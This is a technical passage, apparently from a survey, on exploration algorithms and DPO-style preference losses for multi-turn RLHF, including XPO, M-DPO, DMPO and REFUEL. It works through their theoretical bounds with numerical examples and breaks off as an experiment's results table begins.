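Suppose the reference policy gives reply A 99.9% of the time and reply B otherwise, and that B has reward 1 and A has reward 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives B about 96% of the time. But until B appears, every comparison is between A and A, and the DPO loss is the same for all policies, so refitting gives no reason to change the policy. B first appears after about 500 rounds on average. If success requires an equally unusual reply at each of two turns, the first success takes about 500,000 rounds.

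### Comparing the two most uncertain candidates

The standard remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favorable explanation consistent with the data. The learner then either earns a high reward or gets evidence that the explanation is wrong. Pessimism suits a fixed log, where the learner can't test its guesses in new conversations.

*Dueling RL* applies this idea to comparisons of whole conversations. The reward is linear in known features $\phi(\tau)$ of the conversation. If the learner also knows how users respond, it can calculate the average features $\phi(\pi)$ of any policy. Each round has three steps:

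1. Fit the reward weights to all the comparisons so far by logistic regression.
2. Keep every policy that might still be the best, meaning that no other policy beats it by more than the remaining uncertainty. Call this set $\Pi_t$.
3. Choose two policies from $\Pi_t$, hold one conversation with each, and ask the rater which is better.

The choice in the third step is

$$(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_t}\big\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

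where $V_t$ adds up the outer products of the feature differences from earlier rounds, plus a small multiple of the identity. The norm is large in directions that earlier pairs explored little. Suppose the features record which turns had good replies, and the comparisons have settled the first nine turns but not the tenth. The remaining candidates then agree on nine turns, and the algorithm picks two that differ at the tenth.

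Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing informative pairs using a similar norm, which would keep selecting the most lopsided pair. Restricting the choice to policies that are plausible winners avoids this problem late in training. At the start, however, every policy is a plausible winner, so the first comparison may well be between ten replies of one kind and ten of the other.

Over $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of order

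$$(\kappa+BW)\,d\sqrt T,$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ and $W$ bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and $\kappa$ is again the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid. The number of turns $H$ enters through $B$, which can grow in proportion to $H$. (The abstract has a factor $S$ that seems to be the bound on the weights. The theorem itself doesn't depend on the number of states.)

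The dependence on $d$ and $T$ is nearly optimal, but saturation makes $\kappa$ very large. In the sum version with ten features, the bound on the average loss falls below half a point only after about 190 billion rounds. If the learner must also learn how users respond, the regret bound has the additional terms $H^2\sqrt{SAdT}$ and $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ for $S$ states and $A$ replies. These terms make the bound useless when every transcript is a state.

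The features can also represent an all-or-nothing score, but if the perfect pattern is unknown, this requires a separate feature for each of the 1,024 patterns, and $d$ doubles with every further turn. A single feature that marks the perfect pattern would make $d$ equal to 1, but defining that feature requires already knowing the pattern that exploration is meant to find.

### Asking the rater only when the candidates disagree

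The number of human judgments can differ from the number of conversations. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, put an interface between the rater and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that takes numerical rewards. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the rater's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a conversation $\tau$, the interface computes how much higher each function scores $\tau$ than a fixed conversation $\tau_0$. If the functions nearly agree on this difference, the interface returns it without asking the rater. Otherwise, the rater compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward by inverting the sigmoid.

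The algorithm holds exactly as many conversations as it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid and $g(\varepsilon)$ is the reward error that the algorithm can tolerate while still reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$. The eluder dimension $d_R$ is the length of the longest sequence of conversations in which each one can still come as a surprise. That is, two candidate rewards can nearly agree on all the earlier conversations and disagree on the next. For linear rewards, $d_R$ is about the number of features. For the all-or-nothing version it is about 1,000, because finding out about one pattern leaves the others open.

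A rater could also compare single turns. When the states fit in a table, Wang and colleagues use known algorithms and need about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ conversations and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. In the sum version, where the state is the turn number, a gap of half a point requires about 80,000 conversations and 4 million comparisons. These comparisons cover only about 20 combinations of turn and reply, so the rater would judge each one about 200,000 times.

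The theorem treats those 200,000 answers as independent, but real raters may just repeat their earlier answers. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about a version of their method based on rankings. They also assume that the sigmoid is known, and prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if it isn't. When raters compare whole conversations, saturation again makes the number of answers required grow exponentially, through the factor $1/\alpha^2$.

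The interface leaves exploration to the reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF usually starts with a complete reward model, but Wang and colleagues point out that, without a good existing dataset, collecting the conversations to train it is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

### How different the conversations can be

Coverability, the per-turn coverage under the best possible data distribution $\mu$, measures how much there is to explore. For a class $\Pi$ of policies, it equals

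$$C_{cov}=\min_\mu\max_{h,\,\pi\in\Pi}\,\sup_{s,y}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,y)}{\mu_h(s,y)}=\max_h\sum_{s,y}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}d_h^\pi(s,y).$$

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the measure and proves that the two expressions are equal. The second, which is easier to calculate, is the sum over all combinations of state and reply of the highest probability with which any policy in the class can reach that combination. This sum is achievable because choosing $\mu_h$ proportional to the highest probabilities makes every ratio at most the sum. No distribution can achieve a smaller value, because each highest probability is at most $C_{cov}\,\mu_h(s,y)$ and $\mu_h$ adds up to 1.

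Now let the state be the transcript. If the user always answers the same way, there are $2^h$ possible sequences of replies up to turn $h$, and each is produced with certainty by some policy. The sum is therefore 1,024 at the tenth turn. An unpredictable user makes more transcripts possible but doesn't change the sum. A policy can't control the user's messages, so the highest probability it can give a transcript is the probability of the user's messages given the replies. These probabilities add up to 1 for each sequence of replies, so the total over all 1,024 sequences is still 1,024. With $A$ possible replies per turn, coverability is $A^H$.

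Restricting the class of policies can lower coverability in several ways. A class of $N$ policies has coverability of at most $N$, since one could collect an equal share of conversations from each policy. Coverability is also lower when every policy chooses its replies randomly at each turn, because no such policy can make a particular conversation very likely. The table gives the coverability of four classes when there are two kinds of reply.

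| Policies in the class | 10 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | 1,024 | $10^{30}$ |
| Each reply always has a probability of 10% to 90% | 357 | $3\times10^{25}$ |
| Each reply always has a probability of 40% to 60% | 6.2 | 83 million |
| One kind of reply up to some turn, the other kind afterward | 11 | 101 |

The last class could describe an assistant that asks questions for a while and then gives answers. Its coverability grows only linearly because a single decision, when to switch, determines all the replies. Language models also make correlated decisions, since the same weights produce every reply, but that doesn't establish how low their coverability is. A learner restricted to this class will also never find the best assistant if that assistant has to go back to asking questions after its first answer.

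### Exploring with one score per conversation

The coverability bound that Chen and colleagues prove for outcome labels comes from an exploration algorithm with nearly the same losses as Ren's OPAC. The learner again fits turn rewards $R$ and a Q-function $f$. The loss on totals, $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RM}}$, is unchanged, but the Bellman error $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}$ now assumes the best reply at every later turn. And where OPAC favors explanations in which the current policy does poorly, this algorithm favors explanations that promise a high score:

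$$(f,R)=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F,\,R\in\mathcal R}\;\lambda\max_y f_1(s_1,y)-\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}(f;R)-\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RM}}(R).$$

The new policy $\pi$ always gives the reply with the highest value under $f$. The algorithm then runs $H$ conversations. In the $h$-th conversation, it follows $\pi$ for the first $h$ turns and a fixed policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the rest.

The switch to a fixed policy makes it possible to learn about individual turns from totals. Suppose $\pi$ always gives the good reply in the sum version and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ tosses a coin. The expected total is 6.5 if the switch comes after three turns and 7 if it comes after four. Only the policy for the fourth reply differs, so the increase of 0.5 is that reply's contribution, which is also its advantage under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Adding these differences over all turns gives $J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$,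 as in the performance-difference identity.

For totals between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{C_{cov}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

conversations, where $d$ measures the size of the function classes on a logarithmic scale. Two of the factors of $H$ come from the number of rounds and the third from the $H$ conversations in each round. A comparable algorithm that sees a reward at every turn has a bound smaller by only one factor of $H$. For ten turns, $d=10$ and a gap of 0.05, the bound is 44 million conversations for the class that switches once and 4 billion for the class of all policies. Both figures are far from tight, since simply trying all the patterns of an all-or-nothing task takes at most 1,024 scores.

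The theorem assumes realizability and completeness, and the algorithm must solve a difficult optimization problem in every round. But it allows user responses to be random, which makes it more relevant to dialogue than most of the simpler methods.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, the algorithm pairs each exploratory conversation with one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and, like OPAC, uses logistic regression instead of least squares. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, it also subtracts a baseline, as FREEHAND does. The baseline here is the estimated value of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

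Chen and colleagues describe the resulting data requirement as the same, but they leave out a constant that depends on how decisive raters are. Their proof gives it as $4e^{2\gamma}/\gamma^2$ when a gap of $z$ in the total leads to a win probability of $\sigma(\gamma z)$. The constant is about 30 for $\gamma=1$. For $\gamma=10$, which corresponds to an ordinary Bradley–Terry rater and ten turns worth 1 each, it is about 19 million. The opponent also stays fixed throughout, so saturation worsens as the policy improves.

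### Why fitting the reward first can fail

It would be simpler to fit a reward model to the totals after each round and then explore optimistically as if that model were correct. Chen and colleagues show that this can leave the learner stuck forever. In their example, a conversation has two turns and only the second reply matters. Two explanations are possible:

| | First turn | Second turn, reply A | Second turn, reply B |
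|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Any conversation that ends with B has a total of 0.39 under both explanations. If the learner starts with B, the data can't rule out the false rewards, and the fitting step may choose them every time. B is the better reply under the false rewards, so the learner keeps choosing it. Optimism doesn't correct this, because it applies only to values calculated from a reward model the learner has already accepted. The loss is only 0.01 per conversation, but more data never removes it.

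Joint optimism avoids this failure. Reply A has a predicted total of 0.40 under the true rewards, while no reply has a predicted total above 0.39 under the false ones, so the learner adopts the true rewards and tries A. If the prediction had been wrong, the learner would have found out from the new total. The example relies on the fitting step breaking ties in the worst way, and a developer could avoid this particular failure by sometimes choosing replies at random. Over many turns, though, random replies have the original problem, because the one informative conversation may require a long sequence of unlikely choices.

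### An exploration bonus for DPO

Xie and colleagues found a much simpler way to add optimism for language models. Their algorithm, XPO (exploratory preference optimization), adds one term to the online DPO loss. In each round it draws one response $\tau_i$ from the current policy and one response $\tilde\tau_i$ from the reference policy, and a rater compares them. With $\tau_i^w$ for the winner and $\tau_i^l$ for the loser, the next policy minimizes

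$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau_i)-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_i^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_i^l)}\Big).$$

The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first sum rewards the policy for making the reference responses less likely. In the example with replies A and B, nearly every reference response is A, so this bonus shifts probability to B before B has appeared. A few comparisons then show that B is better. If B had been worse, the DPO loss would have reversed the shift.

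This counts as optimism because of an identity that DPO also relies on. For the optimal penalized policy $\pi^\star$ and its value $V^\star$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}=r(\tau)-V^\star(s_1).$$

A policy therefore contains an implicit estimate of how good each response is relative to the best achievable value. If the policy makes ordinary responses unlikely, that estimate implies that much better ones exist.

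After $T$ comparisons, the best policy found along the way has a gap in penalized reward of at most order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{cov}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}},$$

up to logarithms of $T$. $R$ is the largest total reward, $V/\beta$ is a limit on how far any policy's log-probabilities may differ from the reference policy's, and $C_{cov}$ is now coverability over whole conversations. When the state is the transcript, this is the same as per-turn coverability. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so XPO can succeed where online DPO provably fails. It still has the exponential cost of a large reward range. In a small experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with less preference data.

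The guarantee requires deterministic transitions, which always hold within a single reply but not when a user might answer in more than one way. Suppose the assistant has only one possible reply, after which the user is satisfied or dissatisfied with equal probability, for a score of 1 or 0. The optimal policy is the reference policy, so the left side of the identity is always zero, while the right side is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, depending on the user. Xie and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective isn't suitable for random transitions without changes. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for deterministic environments, which needs neither a separate reward class nor completeness and holds one conversation per round, but its bound grows like $H^4$ instead of $H^3$.

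*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they choose which pairs to compare. It proposes targeting the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The regret is then of order $T^{(b+1)/(b+2)}$, where $b>0$ is a tuning parameter, and is polynomial in all the other quantities. This result covers only a bandit without prompts.

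*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures success by preference regret, which counts lost win probability instead of lost reward. This follows a line of work that avoids the exponential dependence on the reward range. In long conversations, lost win probability and lost reward can differ greatly. In the sum version, the perfect policy almost always beats both a policy with five bad turns and one with ten, so their preference regret is almost the same, although the second loses twice as much reward.

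Deliberate exploration may also be unnecessary when the data are varied enough. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves that regret can grow only as a power of $\log T$ when the learner simply follows its current estimate. The proof assumes that the features vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which the paper acknowledges may be restrictive for RLHF. This assumption fits all-or-nothing tasks poorly, because the feature that matters is almost always zero.

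### What the base model must already cover

XPO's data requirement doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the computing requirement does. They count the labels that a learner uses separately from the responses it has to generate, and they assume that the optimal policy has the form

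$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

for $d$ features $\phi$. The learner sees the features of a response only after generating it.

Under these conditions, an algorithm that doesn't label a constant fraction of all possible responses must sometimes generate a number of responses of order

$$\min\big\{C_{traj},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2d/2}\big\},$$

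where $C_{traj}$ now compares the optimal policy with the base model. In the hard case there is one hidden good response. The learner can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{traj}$ attempts, or search through the possible values of $\theta$, which takes exponentially long in $d$. A clever choice of what to label doesn't help if the model almost never produces the response in the first place.

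The quality of the base model therefore matters a lot in long conversations. In the all-or-nothing version, a base model that gives the right reply 90% of the time needs about three attempts to produce a perfect ten-turn conversation, far fewer than the coin-toss policy needs.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computing cost is proportional to $C_{traj}$. In its first phase, the base model generates many pairs of responses, and the learner requests labels only for pairs whose features differ in a new direction. In the second phase, the learner repeatedly fits a reward to the labels and uses it to select among further responses from the base model. It ignores the fitted reward in directions that the first phase covered poorly. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the number of labels is about

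$$N=\frac{R^2d^2}{\beta\min(\varepsilon,\beta)},$$

with no dependence on coverage, and the number of generated responses is about $C_{traj}R^2N^2/\beta^2$. With ten features, $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this comes to 20,000 labels but at least 40 billion responses. The theorem establishes that good coverage is enough for a polynomial running time, but an algorithm that needed this many responses would be of little practical use.

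They also proved, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, that changes to the training loss alone, such as XPO's bonus, can't achieve this efficiency. Under that hypothesis, the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that runs in roughly $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ time. The theorem therefore no longer rules out an efficient version of XPO. The new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential, so a similar theorem might still hold under a weaker assumption, but someone would have to prove it. The lower bound based on coverage doesn't use the hypothesis, so it still holds.

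Exploring one step at a time can reduce computation much further. Foster and colleagues replace $C_{traj}$ with the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability of a reply to the base model's, given the same transcript. With coin-toss replies, this ratio is at most 2, however long the conversation. The improvement is possible because a learner that can recognize a good opening can return to it and search only for the next reply. This takes about two attempts per turn, so ten turns take about 20 attempts instead of 1,024.

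Recognizing a good opening is the hard part when the only label comes at the end. The theorem assumes that the optimal policy at each step has the exponential form above, with a moderate number of known features. In the all-or-nothing version, the learner has to try hundreds of patterns even though the ratio is also at most 2, so the policy can have this form only if the number of features grows exponentially with the number of turns. In the sum version, one feature per turn is enough.

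The method also needs to restart conversations at will. For a mathematical proof, this only means deleting the last few lines and continuing. In a dialogue, the user would also have to forget the deleted turns, so in practice the learner would need a simulated user.

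## Updating the policy when the user's replies are random

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works because an unknown quantity cancels when a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. In a conversation of several turns, a second unknown quantity, which reflects how the user happened to respond, does not cancel. Developers can ignore it, estimate it, or use a method that averages over the user's responses. They must also choose whose conversations to train on, because a model trained only on another model's transcripts may do badly in its own conversations.

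### Why the loss works for one reply

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts the derivation from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of this expression over all replies. Taking logarithms then gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

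Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for a language model because the sum runs over every possible reply. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. The probability that a rater prefers one reply therefore depends only on the two log-ratios. DPO replaces $\pi^\star$ with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy so the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices.

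In the earlier example, the two replies were worth 1 and 0, and the best policy at $\beta=1$ gave the better one 73% of the time. The log-ratios for these replies are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, the true difference in reward.

### What the user's luck adds

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, extend the derivation to $H$ turns by working backward from the last one. Let $r(\tau)$ be the score of the finished conversation. At the last turn, $Q_H(s_H,y_H)=r(\tau)$, and the problem is the same as for a single reply. At every turn,

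$$V_h(s)=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{Q_h(s,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^\star(y\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{(Q_h(s,y)-V_h(s))/\beta}.$$

Before the last turn, $Q_h(s_h,y_h)$ is the average of $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ over the messages the user might send next. (These values also subtract the KL penalties still to come, unlike the $V$ and $Q$ of the earlier sections.) The log-ratio at each turn, multiplied by $\beta$, equals $Q_h-V_h$. Adding this up over the conversation gives

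$$r(\tau)=V_1(s_1)+\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^\star(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,y_h\big]\Big).$$

The value $V_1(s_1)$ cancels when we compare two conversations that open with the same message, as $Z(x)$ did. The last sum adds up how much higher or lower the value was after each of the user's replies than its expected value just before the reply. This sum generally differs between the two conversations, so it stays in the comparison.

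The luck is zero if the user's messages are fully predictable, or if they are random but don't affect the value, as in both versions of the ten-turn example. Within a single reply it is always zero, because the transitions are deterministic. As Gao and colleagues point out, Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO learns a Q-function relies on deterministic transitions, so it doesn't carry over to dialogue. XPO's guarantee has the same limitation.

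Ignoring the randomness in the user's replies can reverse the ranking of two assistant replies. Suppose a technical support assistant can propose an ambitious fix or a modest one, and then always closes the conversation in the same way. The ambitious fix scores 10 for the 30% of users it works for and 0 for the rest. The modest fix always scores 1. The expected scores are 3 and 1, so at $\beta=1$, with a reference policy that proposes each fix half the time, the best policy proposes the ambitious fix 88% of the time.

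When raters compare finished conversations, the ambitious fix wins nearly always if it worked and 27% of the time if it failed, for an overall win rate of 49%. DPO matches that overall rate, so with unlimited data it proposes the ambitious fix only 49% of the time. A weaker KL penalty makes the error worse, and at $\beta=0.01$ the share falls below 1%. A separate reward model could learn different scores for success and failure from the same comparisons because its input includes the user's report, whereas DPO can assign reward only through the assistant's words.

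In other cases, random user replies only weaken the learned preference for good turns. Suppose that in the sum version each of the nine user messages between turns adds or subtracts half a point at random. The standard deviation of their total is then 1.5 points, and it grows like $\sqrt H$. If the policy behaves the same way at every turn, DPO's estimate of the value of a good turn will be about 0.6 instead of 1, and about 0.2 in a conversation of 100 turns. At $\beta=1$ the policy then gives the good reply 65% of the time after training on 10-turn conversations and 55% after training on 100-turn ones, instead of 73%.

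### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong and colleagues drop the luck term and call the resulting loss M-DPO. It is the DPO loss already given for whole conversations, with the log-ratios summed over the assistant's replies only. Dropping the term is valid for their application, in which a model solves mathematics problems by writing Python code and an interpreter returns the output. The same code gives the same output, so the luck term is zero.

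They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, allowing up to six rounds of code per problem. For each problem, they sampled 30 attempts and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. After three iterations, Gemma 1.1 7B's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark.

Ordinary DPO treats the interpreter's output as if the model had written it. Leaving that text out of the loss improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points for all four models on both benchmarks. The same precaution makes sense in dialogue, where the assistant shouldn't learn to write the user's messages. The choice of reference policy made a larger difference. Gemma 1.1 reached only 79.9% and 48.0% on the two benchmarks when it kept its original reference policy instead of switching to the latest model after each iteration.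 Updating the reference lets the model drift further from its starting point, so the method comes closer to maximizing the score with no penalty for drifting.

For chats with a person, Xiong and colleagues say the M-DPO loss is biased and can't lead to the optimal policy. They suggest training a network to estimate $V$, using it to estimate the luck, and adding that estimate to the loss as a margin. In the support example, the margin would be +7 after a success and −3 after a failure, which would restore the correct gap of 2 between the fixes. But training a value network sacrifices much of DPO's simplicity, and Xiong and colleagues left this version for future work.

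They also prove a regret bound that allows random responses, but for a different algorithm. It fits a reward function and a model of the user by maximum likelihood, and assumes that an oracle can compute the best policy for any such pair. A second policy explores where the fitted models are uncertain. Under favorable conditions, the regret after $T$ rounds is of order

$$\kappa B\sqrt{d_R T}+B^2H\sqrt{d_P T},$$

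ignoring logarithms, where $B$ is the largest score, $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid, and $d_R$ and $d_P$ measure how hard the rewards and the user are to learn. The practical version replaces the exploring policy with samples from the previous iteration's model, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments.

### Penalizing visits instead of replies

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the KL penalty. The usual one compares the probabilities that two policies give to a reply. Theirs compares how often the policies reach each combination of transcript and reply, with each later turn discounted by a factor $\gamma$. If $d^\pi(s,y)$ is this discounted frequency and $r(s,y)$ is the reward of a turn, the optimum is

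$$d^\star(s,y)=\frac{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,y)\,e^{r(s,y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

A single constant $Z$ now serves all transcripts. It still doesn't cancel between conversations of different lengths, because the longer one contains more copies of it, so Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's reward by its discounted length. The user's probabilities appear in both frequencies and cancel. The resulting loss, DMPO, has the same form as M-DPO but gives turn $h$ of $H$ the weight

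$$\phi(h,H)=\frac{\gamma^{h-1}\,(1-\gamma^{H-h+1})}{1-\gamma^{H}}.$$

For ten turns and $\gamma$ close to 1, the weights fall steadily from 1 at the first turn to 0.1 at the last. At $\gamma=0$ only the first turn counts. Early replies change fastest in training because their weights are high, but the policy that fits the data perfectly changes late replies most. In the sum version every good turn adds the same amount to the total, so the tenth turn needs ten times the log-odds of the first to make up for its low weight. At $\beta=1$ the fitted policy would give a good reply 73% of the time at the first turn and 99.995% at the tenth.

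DMPO doesn't solve the problem of luck. In the support example, its optimum would make successful conversations far more common relative to failed ones, but the assistant can't choose which users the ambitious fix works for. Because the first turn has a weight of 1 and the closing reply never varies, DMPO produces the same policy as M-DPO, which proposes the ambitious fix 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and describe their loss as a good approximation.

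DMPO was tested on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. *SDPO* (2025) applied the idea to social dialogue. It takes segments of equal length from a good and a bad conversation, beginning at the turn where the bad one went wrong, so $Z$ cancels without normalization. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) used DMPO for agents that operate a computer terminal. A terminal usually responds to a command in a predictable way, so randomness should matter less there than with a person.

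### Training on another policy's histories

Gao and colleagues object to covariate shift in methods that train only the last reply. This shift can make a model look much better on logged transcripts than in its own conversations.

Suppose a model is trained on a flawless assistant's log and gives a bad reply 5% of the time when the transcript so far has no mistakes. The log contains no mistakes to recover from, so after its own first mistake the model replies well only half the time. Over ten turns, it would average 0.5 bad replies when tested on logged transcripts but 1.4 in its own conversations. Over 100 turns, the averages would be 5 and 41.

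Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, bound how quickly such differences can build up. Let $\varepsilon_h$ measure how far the learned policy's replies differ from the logging policy's at turn $h$, averaged over logged transcripts, and let each turn's reward have size at most $R$. Then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\mu)|\le R\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\varepsilon_h.$$

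An early deviation counts most because it affects all later transcripts. If the deviations are equal, the sum is 55 times the deviation at one turn for ten turns and 5,050 times for 100. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the error as quadratic in the number of turns, but that applies to rewards given at every turn. If the only reward is a score of at most $R$ at the end, as in their own experiments, the same argument gives $R\sum_h\varepsilon_h$, which grows linearly. The inequality is only an upper limit on how much two policies' scores can differ. A policy that departs from the log may do better, so the bound doesn't show that training on logged histories must fail.

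### REFUEL step by step

*Regressing the Relative Future*, the 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues, addresses both problems with an algorithm called REFUEL. It trains on the current policy's own conversations and averages out the user's luck. In each iteration, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates many pairs of conversations as follows:

1. Pick a turn $h$ at random and let $\pi_t$ converse with the user up to that turn. This produces the transcript $s_h$.
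2. Sample two replies, $y$ and $y'$, from $\pi_t$.
3. Finish the conversation separately after each reply, with $\pi_t$ writing all the later ones.
4. Score both finished conversations with a reward model. Call the scores $r$ and $r'$.

The next policy is the one that minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$\bigg[\beta\bigg(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s_h)}\bigg)-(r-r')\bigg]^2.$$

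Here $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying from the current policy, not from a fixed reference.

Ideally, each update would multiply the probability of a reply by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is its Q-value under $\pi_t$, and then normalize. As in DPO, the normalizing constant is the same for both replies and cancels. The Q-values are unknown, but the average of $r-r'$ over the user's possible responses equals the difference between them. A least-squares fit estimates the average of its targets, so randomness in the user's responses adds noise but no bias. In the support example, the average difference is 2. At $\beta=1$, one update raises the probability of the ambitious fix from 50% to 88%, as the ideal update would.

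This requires numerical scores. DPO learns from pairwise preferences, and its sigmoid compresses large score differences before they are averaged. REFUEL also has to resume conversations from earlier transcripts, so in practice it needs a simulated user.

Working with pairs of replies also makes fitting easier. Suppose two replies both have a Q-value of 1, but the model's features can only give them equal and opposite values. The model can still represent the difference between the Q-values, which is zero, and REFUEL only has to fit that difference. Gao and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that their condition on the policy class is strictly weaker than the one in a standard analysis of policy-gradient methods.

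### What the theorem needs

With the constants from its proof, REFUEL's guarantee is that at least one of the policies from $T$ updates satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_t)\le 2CH\sqrt{\frac{\ln Y}{T}}+H\sqrt{\frac{C_sC_y\,\epsilon}{2}}.$$

$Y$ is the number of possible replies, $C$ is a limit on the size of the estimated advantages, and $\epsilon$ is again the mean squared error of the regression. $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^\star$ reaches a transcript more often than the policies produced in training, and $C_y$ is the corresponding factor for giving a reply to a transcript. Apart from $C_s$ and $C_y$, both terms grow only linearly with the number of turns.

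The theorem's shorter form, in $O$ notation, omits the $\ln Y$, which is large for text. With scores between 0 and 1, $C=1$ and ten turns, reducing the first term to 0.05 takes about 110,000 updates if there are two possible replies, and about 370 million if replies are 200 tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. Starting from a pretrained model lowers this number, as it does for OPAC. Gao and colleagues ran two updates in their main experiment.

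The regression has to be accurate at every update. If the training policies in the ten-turn example always give the good reply at least 90% of the time, $C_sC_y$ is at most 2.9 for the perfect policy. To reduce the second term to 0.05, the typical error in the predicted differences must then be below 0.004. If one of the training policies is the coin-toss policy, $C_sC_y$ is 1,024 and the error must be below 0.0002.

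Coverage is measured against every policy produced during training, so the worst of them determines the bound. The theorem assumes training starts from a policy that picks uniformly among all replies. With 200-token replies, such a policy gives each reply a probability of $10^{-1000}$, so $C_y is enormous unless $\pi^\star$ also spreads its probability very widely. A pretrained model is a much better starting point, but $C_s$ can still grow exponentially with the number of turns when the state is the transcript.

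Finally, REFUEL doesn't explore deliberately. In the all-or-nothing version under the coin-toss policy, a batch of 200 pairs has at least a two-in-three chance of containing no perfect conversation. All the scores are then zero, so the regression gives no signal for changing the policy. The error $\epsilon$ is small, because predicting no difference between any two replies has a mean squared error of only 0.0002. The theorem still holds, but multiplying this error by the coverage gives a bound of 3.2, which guarantees nothing because the score can't exceed 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, without strategic exploration, methods of this kind shouldn't be expected to compete with the best possible policy.

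### The five-turn experiment

In the main experiment, from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B simulated the user and REFUEL trained Llama 3 8B. The conversations started from prompts in UltraInteract, a dataset that includes many reasoning tasks, and lasted up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts.

The most informative baselines use REBEL, a single-turn method with the same kind of regression as REFUEL. The first trains only on the last reply in logged transcripts. The second also uses logged transcripts, but it branches into two conversations at any turn and completes both, so it optimizes long-term reward. The third trains only on the last reply, but the current policy generates the history. REFUEL combines the second baseline's branching with the third's policy-generated histories. The table gives the percentage of comparisons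 won at each turn.

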